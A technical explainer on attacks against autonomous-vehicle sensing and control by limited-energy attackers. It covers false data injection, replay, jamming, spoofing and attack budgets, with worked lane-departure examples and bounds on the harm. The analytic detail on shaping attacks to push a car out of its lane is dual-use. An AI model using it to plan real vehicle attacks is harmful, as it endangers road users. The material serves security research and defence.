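# Attacks on the Sensing and Control of Autonomous Vehicles by Attackers with Limited Energy

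## How an autonomous vehicle senses and steers, and where an attacker can interfere

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle driven by software. Sensors measure the surroundings and the vehicle's own motion, a computer uses those measurements to choose steering, throttle and brake commands, and actuators carry out the commands. In a perception attack, the attacker makes the sensors, or the software that interprets their data, produce false output, such as a position half a metre to the left of the real one. In an actuation attack, the attacker changes the steering, throttle or brake command after the driving software has chosen it. Researchers who study these attacks usually assume an attack budget, which is a stated limit on the size, energy, duration or number of interferences, and then work out how much harm an attacker can do within it.

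An autonomous vehicle senses, decides, acts and senses the result many times a second. Engineers call this feedback cycle the closed loop. An error that enters at one point travels round the loop, which may reduce it or act on it in full, depending on where it entered.

### One cycle of the loop

The cycle starts with sensors that measure quite different things:

- A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. It does not measure distance directly.
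- A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, which gives a cloud of points with a distance to each.
- A radar does something similar with radio waves, and the shift in their frequency also gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes.
- A satellite-positioning receiver works out where it is from the arrival times of signals that carry their time of transmission and the satellite's position.
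- An inertial unit measures acceleration and the rate at which the vehicle turns.
- Wheel-speed sensors measure how fast each wheel rotates, from which software derives speed and distance travelled.

Software then uses these measurements to estimate the vehicle's state, meaning where it is, how it is moving and what is around it. This involves both perception, such as finding lane markings in an image, and reconciling overlapping readings that never quite agree. The software must also infer some quantities that no sensor measures. Eslami, Yu and Pirani (2026), in *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics*, point out that cars in practice cannot measure their sideways velocity directly, so software has to estimate it from other measurements, such as turning rate and sideways acceleration.

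The vehicle then plans a route, followed by a manoeuvre for the next few seconds, and a controller turns the manoeuvre into commands. The planner and controller often run at different speeds. In the design described in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018), the planner recomputes a path ten times a second and looks three seconds ahead, while the controller corrects steering and wheel torque a hundred times a second to keep to that path. Controllers of this kind usually ignore obstacles and rely on the planner for a path that avoids them.

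The actuators are the steering motor, the brakes and the engine or drive motor. They have limits, which Polack and colleagues set at 8 metres per second squared for braking, 6 for acceleration, and about 29 degrees per second for changes in steering angle. After the vehicle moves, the sensors measure the new situation and the cycle begins again.

*SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 71 papers on sensor attacks against cars, drones and warehouse vehicles, traces seven routes by which a false reading can lead to a wrong action. In one of the shorter routes, a false inertial reading can destabilise a drone's controller without involving the planner. In a longer one, a phantom obstacle in the lidar data passes through perception and planning and causes hard braking on a motorway. Two of the seven routes go through the sensing and control loop twice. In one of these, false inertial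 data triggers unnecessary image stabilisation, which blurs the camera's picture, and on the next pass the object detector misclassifies what is in it.

### Separate modules or one network

A modular autonomous vehicle has separate stages for perception, planning and control. Engineers can build and test each module separately, and can often identify which one caused an error. However, according to Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the connections between modules are fragile. A perception module tuned to score well at detecting objects may serve the planner poorly, and information is lost each time one module passes its output to the next. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) notes that errors in early modules also carry through to later ones.

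The alternative is end-to-end driving, which in its narrowest form uses a single neural network to convert a camera image into a steering angle. PilotNet, which learned from recordings of human drivers, steered a real car on real roads this way. Guan and colleagues observe that many current end-to-end systems also keep internal maps, object lists or predicted trajectories. Developers train all the parts of these systems together to improve the final driving plan, so "end-to-end" now refers more to this joint training than to the number of parts.

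Much of the older attack literature assumes a modular design. Xu and colleagues left end-to-end systems out in 2022 because they judged them not ready for commercial use. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that these systems are now displacing modular pipelines as the industry's dominant strategy, for now with a human supervising. The shift makes only a limited difference to an attacker, since a misleading image misleads either design. It may matter more to the defender, because a modular car represents the lane position as a number that another component can check, while a pure image-to-steering network may not contain that number at all.

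Both designs amount to a driving policy, a rule that turns observations into commands. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the observation from the state because imprecise sensors can make the two differ. In a perception attack, the attacker deliberately increases that difference.

### The two attack equations

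Control theorists usually write both kinds of attack as additions:

$$\tilde{y}_t = y_t + a^y_t \qquad \text{(perception attack)}$$

$$\tilde{u}_t = u_t + a^u_t \qquad \text{(actuation attack)}$$

The subscript $t$ counts time steps. In the first line, $y_t$ is the true reading, which the sensor would have delivered without an attacker, $a^y_t$ is the sensor attack signal, and $\tilde{y}_t$ is the attacked reading that reaches the driving software. In the second line, $u_t$ is the command from the driving software, $a^u_t$ is the actuator attack signal, and $\tilde{u}_t$ is the command the vehicle applies. Each of these quantities is a list of numbers, one per sensor or actuator channel. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) uses this form for industrial plants under networked control and adds a matrix of zeros and ones that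 selects the channels the attacker can reach. If the attacker can reach only the steering, the matrix has only zeros for the other channels.

Several attacks with separate names differ only in the choice of attack signal. In false data injection, the attacker chooses the signal freely, and the simplest case is a constant bias. In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine readings and delivers them again after a delay $\tau$, so that $a^y_t = y_{t-\tau} - y_t$. Blocking a signal can be described the same way, because digital controllers commonly keep the last value they received when nothing new arrives. Teixeira and colleagues use this to write blocking as $a^y_t = y_{\text{last}} - y_t$.

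An attacker who replays or blocks data does not choose the size of the signal, which depends on how far the true reading has moved since the recording or the last message. On a straight road at constant speed, the difference in measured speed or turning rate stays close to zero, so the attack has little effect until something else disturbs the car. Xu and colleagues leave jamming out of their survey partly because it blocks data without letting the attacker decide what replaces it, and partly because it is generally easy to notice.

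Physical spoofing changes what reaches the sensor without tampering with the vehicle's electronics. An attacker can transmit counterfeit satellite signals, aim a laser at a lidar, or put a sticker on a road sign. For a sensor that outputs a few numbers, the first equation still describes the result. A spoofed satellite receiver, for example, reports the true position plus a shift. The attacker has to produce that shift through the sensor's physical response to the false signal, and may not get exactly the shift they intended.

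The equation fits cameras badly because the size of the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images is a poor guide to its effect. A repainted lane line alters few pixels but might move the estimated lane by a metre, while a passing cloud alters nearly all of them and should not move it. In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) drop the sum for cameras and let the attacker substitute whole images. If $x_t$ is the car's true state and $G$ is the process that turns a state into an image, the software receives $G(x_t - s_t)$ instead of $G(x_t)$ and drives as though the car were in state $x_t - s_t$, which they call the "fake state". For a car that keeps to the centre of its lane, this amounts to shifting the picture left or right. They doubt that spoofing from outside could produce such images, so their attacker alters them digitally, in the camera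 or on their way to the computer.

An attacker can also act on the vehicle directly, for example by shoving it with another car. Neither equation covers this kind of interference, because the shove changes neither the reading nor the command. Teixeira and colleagues represent physical attacks with a separate term in the equation of motion. In their example, a pump took water from an irrigation system while falsified level readings concealed the loss.

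### What a threat model has to state

Without restrictions on $a^y_t$ and $a^u_t$, the equations put no meaningful limit on the harm an attacker can do. A threat model supplies these restrictions, and it has to state what the attacker can reach, knows, and wants, whether the attack must go unnoticed, and what the attacker's budget is.

Teixeira and colleagues divide an attacker's access into the ability to read signals and the ability to alter them. Reading signals does no harm by itself, but it lets the attacker record data to replay later. Attacks also differ in the knowledge they require. Replaying sensor data requires none, while some coordinated attacks on sensors and actuators require a full model of the vehicle, its controller and its alarm. Teixeira and colleagues define a set of safe states and count an attack as successful once the system leaves that set. In papers on reinforcement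 learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect reward, the attacker often tries to minimise the total reward or steer the vehicle to a chosen state. An attacker benefits from staying undetected because an alarm may trigger a fallback that ends the attack.

Published threat models differ enough that results obtained under one do not always apply under another. Xu and colleagues assume an outsider who can disturb the surroundings or the sensor data but cannot install software or change settings. Khazraei and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the system's dynamics and architecture completely, can alter camera images before they reach the computer, and has the computing power to plan ahead. They justify this as worst-case analysis, which is reasonable for evaluating defences, because a defence that works against their attacker also works against any weaker one. But a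 successful attack that relies on full knowledge is weak evidence that someone at the roadside could do the same.

A complete description of an attacker can be short. For example, the attacker can shift the measured lane position by at most half a metre and can change nothing else. The attacker has driven the same model of car but has never seen its code, and wants to force the car out of its lane within ten seconds, which must be done without raising an alarm.

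### The bicycle model

Working out what such an attacker achieves takes a model of how the car moves. The usual one merges the two front wheels into a single steered wheel and the two rear wheels into a single fixed one, which leaves a bicycle that cannot fall over. With the rear wheel as the reference point,

$$\dot{X} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{Y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta,$$

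where $X$ and $Y$ are the position on the road, $\theta$ the heading, $v$ the speed, $\delta$ the angle of the front wheel and $L$ the distance between the wheels. A dot means rate of change. Throttle and brake change $v$, and steering changes $\delta$. *Real-Time Constrained Trajectory Planning and Vehicle Control for Proactive Autonomous Driving* (2019) adds a useful refinement by separating the commanded steering angle from the actual one, which follows it with a lag. An actuation attack corrupts the command, so the lag smooths a very brief one before it reaches the wheels.

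The model ignores tyre slip, so it suits slow driving and gentle curves but not a racing car. Polack and colleagues consider it valid only when sideways acceleration is below half the available friction times gravity. On a dry road at 60 kilometres per hour, that rules out curves with a radius below about 57 metres. For harder manoeuvres, Eslami and colleagues use a dynamic version that tracks sideways velocity and turning rate and includes the car's mass and tyre stiffness. This version also fails once the tyres reach their limit and extra steering no longer produces proportionally more sideways force.

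### One false lane position, one biased steering command

The model is even simpler on a straight road. *Vehicle steering*, a worked example from python-control, a software library for control engineers, linearises it about straight-line motion at constant speed. If $e$ is the distance from the lane centre, with left as positive, then $\dot{e} = v\theta$ and $\dot{\theta} = (v/L)\,\delta$ for small angles.

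Eslami and colleagues simulate a hatchback with 2.91 metres between its axles. Suppose it is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, and its controller steers 2.4 degrees back towards the centre for each metre of measured offset and adds 0.7 degrees against each degree of heading error. Without an attack, the car returns to the centre in two to three seconds without overshooting.

If an attacker adds half a metre to the measured lane position, a car in the centre of the lane appears to be half a metre to the left, and the controller steers right. The car can run parallel to the lane only with its wheel straight, and the controller holds the wheel straight only when the measured position is zero. That happens when the car is half a metre to the right of the centre, and the car stays there for as long as the attacker keeps up the bias.

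In the second attack, the sensor readings are accurate, but the attacker adds one degree to every steering command, so the car begins to drift left. The sensors detect the drift, and the controller steers right until its command reaches one degree and cancels the attacker's. The controller steers 2.4 degrees per metre of offset, so this happens at an offset of 0.42 metres.

| Distance from lane centre | Steering biased by 1°, no feedback | Steering biased by 1°, with feedback | Lane reading false by 0.5 m |
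|---|---|---|---|
| after 1 second | 0.83 m | 0.25 m | 0.30 m |
| after 2 seconds | 3.3 m | 0.38 m | 0.45 m |
| after 3 seconds | 7.5 m | 0.41 m | 0.49 m |
| in the long run | keeps growing | 0.42 m | 0.50 m |

The last two columns are similar only because of the sizes chosen for the example. A controller that responded twice as strongly to offset would halve the 0.42 metres but leave the 0.50 metres unchanged. Many controllers also have integral action, which means they add up the measured error over time and keep steering harder until it disappears. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) gives a short proof that such a loop, if it is stable, can settle only where the error is zero. Integral action therefore returns the car to the centre under the biased command, but it doesn't help against the false reading, because the measured error is already zero when the car is half a metre off centre.

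Åström's general formulas show that this is no accident of the example. Let $P$ be the car's response from steering to lane offset, and $C$ the controller's response from measured offset to steering. Then

$$e = \frac{P}{1+PC}\,a^u \;-\; \frac{PC}{1+PC}\,a^y .$$

For slow signals $PC$ is large. The first fraction then shrinks towards $1/C$, so a stronger controller reduces the effect of the actuator attack. The second fraction approaches one, so the car reproduces the sensor attack at nearly full size with the sign reversed. A controller that holds the lane well against a corrupted steering command will therefore also follow a corrupted lane position closely. For very fast signals $PC$ is small, so a rapidly changing sensor reading shakes the steering more than it moves the car.

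A controller can correct an actuation attack only up to the limit of what the actuator can counter, and any steering bias beyond that goes uncorrected. Feedback also suppresses disturbances only at some frequencies and, in a loop with realistic lags, amplifies them at others. Åström compares this effect to a water bed that rises in one place when pushed down in another. Guan and colleagues describe how policies trained to imitate human drivers can stray from the human's path into situations that are rare in their training data, after which their errors compound. A steering bias could push such a policy into those situations, where its corrections are least reliable.

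This correction depends on accurate readings. Eslami and colleagues simulated an attacker who recorded ten seconds of the hatchback's motion readings and then replayed them while biasing the steering. The controller received normal-looking readings while the car's actual motion departed from them. With its feedback cut off this way, a car is in the situation shown in the first column of the table.

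## What it means for an attacker to have a limited budget

The two attacks on the hatchback shifted the lane position by half a metre and biased the steering by one degree, and the attacker could keep them up indefinitely. Real attackers face tighter limits. A transmitter runs off a battery, a car passes a roadside device in seconds, and a sudden jump in a reading may set off an alarm. Researchers express such limits as a budget, which is a condition on the attack signal, and the attacker may use any signal that meets it. Budgets that sound equally strict can permit very different attacks.

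### Six kinds of budget

In the formulas below, $a_t$ lists the attack signal on every channel at step $t$, and $\lVert a_t\rVert$ is its size, usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The journey lasts $T$ steps, and $x_t$ equals 1 if the attacker interferes at step $t$ and 0 otherwise.

| Budget | Formula | What the attacker can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Size at every step | $\lVert a_t\rVert \le b$ for every $t$ | when to attack and for how long |
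| Attack energy in each period | $\sum_{t \in \text{period } j} \lVert a_t\rVert^2 \le E$ for every $j$ | how to divide $E$ within the period |
| Attack energy over a journey | $\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert a_t\rVert^2 \le E_{\text{total}}$ | whether to save it all for one moment |
| Number of attacked steps | $\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t \le N$ | which steps, and the size at each |
| Share of time | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t \le \Gamma$ | the same, including long unbroken attacks |
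| Number of compromised channels | at most $s$ entries of $a_t$ are ever non-zero | size and timing on those channels |

The cap on size suits an attacker who can act indefinitely but has to avoid conspicuous jumps. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, interpret their budget as either the effort it takes to influence an actuator or the need to stay imperceptible. Actuators also have physical limits. Polack and colleagues allow a steering rate of about 29 degrees per second, or roughly 1.5 degrees per step at 20 steps a second, and the wheels cannot turn further than that in one step, whatever the attacker commands.

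The attacker's budget also depends on how the size of the attack signal is measured. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) limits the signal's largest entry, so the attacker may change every number that the driving policy receives by up to $\epsilon$ at the same time. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated driver that receives 26 numbers about its own motion and the traffic around it. With 26 inputs, a largest-entry cap of $\epsilon$ permits a signal with a Euclidean length of up to about $5.1\epsilon$.

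*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to measure how vulnerable such systems are, describes a cap applied later in the control loop, to the commands that result from falsified readings. The attacker may falsify readings freely as long as these commands stay within set limits, since commands outside them would reveal the attack.

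Energy caps add up the squared size over time. A total for the whole journey fits an attacker with one battery charge, and it also has a mathematical use. Anand and colleagues explain that, for some stable systems, an attacker whom only an alarm restrains could in theory do unlimited damage. A cap on total attack energy makes the worst case finite whenever the closed loop is stable. A cap that renews each period fits an attacker whose equipment has to recharge or cool down, or one who fears an alarm that judges only recent behaviour. (Alarm thresholds are budgets as well, but they limit the residual, which is the difference between a reading and the value that a model of the car predicts.)

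Recent work on learned driving policies often measures an attacker's budget by the number of time steps attacked. Wei and colleagues do this because real disturbances are rare and constant ones would overwhelm the training of the driving policy they want to make robust. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) notes that fewer attacks take less computation. These reasons have more to do with the training procedure than with what would limit a real attacker.

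Short exposure is a better physical reason to limit the number of attacked steps. A car at 60 kilometres per hour crosses a 100-metre stretch of road in six seconds, or 120 steps at 20 steps a second, so a device that reaches only that stretch can attack at most 120 steps. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021) reports this limit in simulation. The object with the misleading pattern left the car's view between the 25th and 30th step, and the optimiser then had difficulty keeping the car near the attacker's target state. Limiting the number of attacked steps does not limit the size of the attack at each step, so the budget also needs a cap on size.

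If a journey has a known length $T$, capping the share of time an attacker can spend attacking is equivalent to capping the total attack time, because the share is the total divided by $T$. On an open-ended journey, a cap on the share is much weaker. *Model-Free Budgeted Attack Scheduling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) defines it as a long-run average and justifies it by limited bandwidth and energy. A long-run average does not limit attacks in any particular minute. Even an attacker limited to 10 per cent of each hour could attack for six minutes without a break.

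Work on blocked communication closes this gap by limiting every interval. If $D(t_1,t_2)$ is the time blocked between $t_1$ and $t_2$, the condition is

$$D(t_1,t_2) \le \kappa + \frac{t_2-t_1}{\tau},$$

where $1/\tau$ is the permitted share and $\kappa$ allows for a short burst. With a share of 10 per cent and a burst allowance of one second, an attacker can block two seconds out of any ten, and 361 seconds out of any hour. *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (2013) treats the case with no burst allowance, in which the blocked time up to $t$ is at most $t/\tau$. *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (2016) adds a second condition of the same shape on how often the blocking may start.

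There are two reasons for these caps. *Finite-Time Stability Under Denial of Service* (2020) argues that countermeasures against jamming keep interruptions short and infrequent. *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2017), in which the attacker can block both measurements and commands, notes that no controller can keep the system stable if the attacker can block without limit.

An attacker who can attack for only a share of the time has to decide at each step whether to attack, without knowing what readings will come later in the drive. The attacker in ud din and colleagues' paper first records normal data and measures how unusual each reading is. For a budget of 30 per cent, it then attacks only when a reading is more unusual than 70 per cent of those in the recording. On two synthetic systems and on recorded data from a heavy truck, the attacked share came within 1 to 2 per cent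 of the target. An older method, which assumes that the residuals follow a bell curve, missed the target by up to 8.96 per cent when large values were more frequent than the curve predicts. At a 30 per cent budget, the older method multiplied the system's degradation by 1.37 instead of the intended 1.84.

The last kind of budget limits access. Breaking into one sensor does not let an attacker into the others, so *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker who can alter only a fixed set of a vehicle's sensors. Readings from the other sensors can expose the false ones. Anand and colleagues give the example of an electric motor that reports its speed and torque. If the attacker falsifies only the speed, the new value may be impossible at the reported torque, so the attacker has to falsify both.

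They also compute the smallest number of channels an attacker must corrupt to stay undetected, as a rough guide to how likely such an attack is. In a standard model of a power network, an attacker who targets one generator must corrupt between two and six additional actuators to stay undetected, depending on the generator.

### Spreading or concentrating the same energy

Suppose the driving software runs at 20 steps a second and the attacker has an energy budget of 0.4 for every two seconds, or 40 steps. If the attacker spreads the budget evenly over $k$ of those steps, the signal has size $\sqrt{0.4/k}$ at each one, and the sizes add up to $\sqrt{0.4\,k}$.

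| Steps attacked | Size at each step | Sum of the sizes | Attack energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.316 | 1.26 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.63 | 0.4 |

Energy grows with the square of the signal, so for the same energy, a small signal spread over many steps gives a larger total push than a large signal over a few. If the signal is a steering bias in degrees and the hatchback's controller doesn't respond, a bias of 0.1 degrees for the full two seconds moves the car 0.33 metres sideways. Four steps of 0.316 degrees at the start move it 0.20 metres in the same time. A bias that starts at about 0.17 degrees and shrinks steadily to zero uses the same energy and moves the car 0.38 metres, because the larger early bias turns the car sooner and leaves more time for the new heading to carry it sideways.

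Concentrating the energy in a few steps is more effective when the targeted component ignores small errors. A component that ignores errors smaller than 0.3 will ignore a signal of 0.1 however long it lasts, but it will react to a signal of 0.316, which a budget of 0.4 can sustain for four steps, or a fifth of a second. An attacker with budget $E$ can hold a signal at a threshold $h$ for at most $E/h^2$ steps. If the component also requires the error to last half a second, an attacker with a budget of 0.4 cannot trigger it.

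By the same arithmetic, an attacker limited to a signal of 0.1 at every step uses at most 0.4 of energy in two seconds, so a defence that withstands every attack with energy up to 0.4 also withstands this one. The reverse doesn't hold, because a defence tested only against signals up to 0.1 may face a single spike more than six times as large from an attacker with the energy budget.

A single budget for the whole journey constrains the attacker even less. A half-hour journey contains 900 two-second periods, so a budget of 0.4 per period adds up to 360. An attacker who can use all 360 in one period can hold a bias of three degrees for two seconds, which is 30 times the bias that the renewable budget would allow.

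An energy budget is also hard to interpret without the step rate. At 100 steps a second, the rate of Polack and colleagues' controller, two seconds contain 200 steps, and an energy of 0.4 permits a constant bias of only about 0.045 per step. The same bias uses five times as much energy as it would at 20 steps a second, because it enters the sum five times as often. Multiplying the sum by the length of a step removes this effect.

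Some published budgets resemble energy budgets but are calculated differently. Lee and colleagues give their look-ahead attacker an allowance $B$ for $H$ steps and subtract the size of each disturbance from it, without squaring. Ten steps of 0.1 then use as much of the allowance as one step of 1, so the attacker can't increase the total push by spreading it over more steps. To match this attacker with one who has only a cap $b$ on the size of each disturbance, they set $b = B/H$. This is right for a sum of sizes, but an energy budget $E$ would require $b = \sqrt{E/H}$.

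### Fixed periods and sliding windows

If the budget renews at fixed times, an attacker can use two periods' budgets back to back. The attacker can use 0.4 over the last four steps of one period and another 0.4 over the first four steps of the next. The car then receives eight consecutive steps of 0.316, a total energy of 0.8 within 0.4 seconds, although neither period exceeds its budget. If the attacker instead uses each budget in a single step, the last of one period and the first of the next, the car receives two spikes of 0.632 in a row.

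A sliding window forbids this. It applies the limit to the most recent $H$ steps at every moment:

$$\sum_{i=t-H+1}^{t} \lVert a_i\rVert^2 \le E \qquad \text{for every } t.$$

Under the sliding window, an attacker that uses 0.4 in four steps must wait until those steps leave the window, almost two seconds later. The long-run allowance is still 0.4 per two seconds, so the sliding window prevents only two bursts in quick succession. Any signal that satisfies the sliding limit also satisfies the fixed-period limit. Conversely, a window of $H$ steps can overlap at most two periods, so halving the budget for each fixed period guarantees that the signal also meets the sliding limit.

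Fixed periods are easier to work with. A simulated attacker needs to know only how much budget remains and when the next period starts, whereas under a sliding window it has to remember what it spent at each of the last 39 steps. Lee and colleagues use fixed blocks of steps to compare their two attackers at an equal overall budget. They mention a variant in which the planning window moves forward with time, but this would be a sliding budget only if the attacker also deducted what it had already spent within the window.

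The choice between fixed periods and a sliding window should depend on why the budget exists. Batteries recharge and transmitters cool gradually, not all at once at fixed times, and one common kind of alarm in Anand and colleagues' review sums the residual over a sliding window of the last $L$ steps. For recharging equipment, the closest match may be the rule for blocked communication, with its steady rate and small burst allowance, applied to energy instead of time. Fixed periods are still a reasonable simplification if the analyst remembers that the true short-term limit is $2E$.

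### One budget for sensors and actuators

An attacker who can reach both the sensors and the actuators could divide a single budget between them, but what the budget permits then depends on the units. If the attacker combines a false lane position in metres with a steering bias in degrees, adding their squares means adding square metres to square degrees. With a budget of 1 for a single step, the attacker can falsify the position by one metre or bias the steering by one degree. If the steering angle is in radians, which control engineers usually use, the same budget permits a steering bias of 57 degrees.

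The remedy is to divide each signal by a reference size before squaring it:

$$\sum_{t \in \text{period } j} \left( \frac{\lVert a^y_t\rVert^2}{s_y^2} + \frac{\lVert a^u_t\rVert^2}{s_u^2} \right) \le E \qquad \text{for every } j.$$

Suppose the reference sizes are half a metre for the sensor, $s_y$, and one degree for the steering, $s_u$. With a budget of 0.4 over 40 steps, an attacker can sustain either a constant steering bias of 0.1 degrees or a constant false sensor offset of 5 centimetres. Splitting the energy equally allows 0.071 degrees and 3.5 centimetres together, which is 71 per cent of each rather than 50. Because the budget limits the sum of squares, spreading the attack across channels increases its total size, just as spreading it over time does. A second channel therefore makes the attacker stronger on the same budget.

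The modeller has to choose the reference sizes, because the mathematics doesn't determine them. One option is to use each channel's normal noise, much as some alarms scale the residual by its usual variance. Another is to use how hard it is for the attacker to produce each signal, if anyone can estimate that.

Weights based on harm would change with the defence under test, which would spoil any comparison between defences. For the hatchback, such weights would equate one degree of steering bias with 0.42 metres of false offset, but this exchange rate applies to only one controller.

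Lin, Chong and Murguia (2025), in *Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities*, put the attacker's actuator and sensor signals into one list $a$ and require $a^{\top} Q a \le 1$. The matrix $Q$ weights the signals and can also make particular combinations of them count more or less toward the limit. The condition applies at every moment, so it limits the signals' joint size but not their total over a period. In their numerical example, a superconducting circuit called a Josephson junction, the attacker reaches only the actuator, so actuator and sensor units never have to be combined. Anand and colleagues report one measure that does use energy for attacks on both actuators and sensors, namely the largest total attack energy that still leaves the residual below the alarm threshold. The form they give has no weights, so its value depends on the units.

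A search of research preprints found no study that tests, on a real or simulated vehicle, this kind of joint budget, shared by sensor and actuator attacks and renewed each period. Anand and colleagues note that researchers commonly assume an attacker can reach the sensors or the actuators but not both, which simplifies the analysis. This assumption may partly explain the lack of studies.

Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, run the closest test on a simulated car, using the CARLA driving simulator. Their attacker can replace either the camera image or the numerical inputs, such as the vehicle's own motion and planned route points, with an older version. Each replacement uses one unit of a shared budget. Counting replacements avoids the units problem, but it treats delaying an image and delaying the numbers as equal, whether or not they are equally hard to do. The budget covers only these inputs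 to the driving policy, not steering, throttle or brake commands.

### Attack energy and physical energy

Attack energy is a sum of squares, in square metres or square degrees, and has no fixed relation to joules. Researchers use the word loosely. Wang, Li and Shi (2025), in *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, report "energy consumption" of about 4,100 and 10,000 per attacked step for two simulated attackers in their longer attack scenario. These figures are weighted squares of speed and steering commands. Their formula, as written, also counts the vehicle's whole command instead of only the part that the attacker added.

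Their attackers have no cap on energy, either. The objective penalizes energy use, so an attacker can use more whenever the extra deviation outweighs the penalty. The one that used about 2.5 times as much energy caused about 2.3 times as much tracking error, but we can't tell from these figures which would do more harm on the same budget.

An attack's physical energy can be unrelated to its mathematical energy. A jammer that blocks a car's speed reading uses full transmitter power even while the car holds a constant speed, when the blocking produces almost no attack signal. An attacker inside the vehicle's network needs no more electricity to write ten degrees into a steering command than to write a tenth of a degree. Because a satellite receiver calculates position from signal arrival times, a counterfeit signal that moves the reported position by ten metres need not be stronger than one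 that moves it by one metre.

Working out what a limit on transmitter power implies for the attack signal requires a model of the sensor or radio link. *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Energy Management over an SINR-Based Network* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2018) provides such a model for an energy-limited jammer. If $\delta_t$ is the power at step $t$, the budget is $\sum_t \delta_t \le \Delta$, where the powers are not squared. A jammer that always uses the same power $\delta$ can attack $\Delta/\delta$ times, rounded down, so with 12 units it can jam four times at power 3 or twice at power 5. More power makes a message more likely to be lost because it lowers the ratio of the sensor's received signal to the jamming and background noise.

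## What theorems say about the harm a limited attacker can do

An energy limit directly restricts only the attack signal, so calculating the harm requires a model of how the car responds. Simple linear models can give an exact answer. The first few calculations, for a car keeping to its lane, are illustrations with round numbers and not published results, but they use most of the ideas behind the published theorems.

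### One push without correction

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide drives along the centre of a lane 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 0.85 metres on each side. An attacker adds a sideways acceleration $a(t)$, and for $T$ seconds nothing corrects it. At the end of that time the car has shifted sideways by

$$d = \int_0^T (T-t)\,a(t)\,dt .$$

The factor $T-t$ appears because a push at time $t$ has $T-t$ seconds left in which to carry the car sideways. The attack energy is $E = \int_0^T a(t)^2\,dt$, which is the sum of squares multiplied by the length of a step. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which bounds the integral of a product by the sizes of its two factors, then gives

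$$|d| \;\le\; \sqrt{\int_0^T (T-t)^2\,dt}\;\sqrt{\int_0^T a(t)^2\,dt} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{E\,T^3}{3}} .$$

An attacker reaches this limit by making the push proportional to $T-t$, so it starts strong and falls steadily to zero. The most effective steering bias in the earlier hatchback example had this shape. A constant push with the same energy reaches 87 per cent of the limit.

Turning the formula round gives the least energy that moves the car by $d$, which is $3d^2/T^3$. For the margin of 0.85 metres:

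| Time without correction | Energy needed | Sideways acceleration at the start | Same push as a steering bias on the hatchback at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.17 m²/s³ | 2.55 m/s² | 1.5° |
| 2 seconds | 0.27 m²/s³ | 0.64 m/s² | 0.38° |
| 4 seconds | 0.034 m²/s³ | 0.16 m/s² | 0.10° |

Doubling the time available to the attacker cuts the energy needed by a factor of eight. If the attack is limited in size instead of energy, doubling the time cuts the size needed by a factor of four. Any delay in noticing or responding to the attack therefore helps an energy-limited attacker a great deal.

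The car is also still moving sideways when it reaches the margin, at 0.64 metres per second in the two-second case. A correction that begins then is too late to keep the car in its lane.

The same reasoning works for any linear model $\dot{x} = Ax + Ba$, where $x$ is the state. The reachable set consists of all the states into which a permitted attack signal could bring the vehicle. Nguyen, Cortés and Kramer (2026), in *Reachability Analysis for Design Optimization*, use the fact that for an energy budget this set is an ellipsoid, with a shape given by a matrix called the reachability Gramian:

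$$W = \int_0^T e^{A(T-t)}BB^{\top}e^{A^{\top}(T-t)}\,dt .$$

For the sideways push, with offset and sideways speed as the two states,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} T^3/3 & T^2/2 \\ T^2/2 & T \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left entry of $W$ is the $T^3/3$ from the first calculation. The least energy that brings the system from rest to a state $x$ is $x^{\top}W^{-1}x$. Shifting a car sideways by $d$ and leaving it parallel to the lane therefore takes at least $12d^2/T^3$, four times the energy needed just to get it across the line, because the attacker also has to stop the sideways motion. *A Controllability Gramain Shaping with LMI Constraints under Bures--Wasserstein Distance* (2026) gives the matching formula for stable systems with unlimited time.

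The best attack under an energy budget tapers off. When the cap is instead on the input's size, Nguyen and colleagues show that the inputs that reach the extreme points of the reachable set only ever switch between the largest and smallest permitted values.

### Budgets that renew while the controller corrects

Now let the controller respond, and let the attacker's budget renew at the start of each period. By the end of a period, the controller has reduced the offset from the start of that period to a fraction $r$ of its size, and the new budget has added at most $h$. If $e_j$ is the size of the offset at the end of period $j$, then

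$$e_{j+1} \le r\,e_j + h, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_j \le h\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{j-1}) < \frac{h}{1-r}$$

for a car that starts in the centre of the lane. This holds however many periods the attack lasts.

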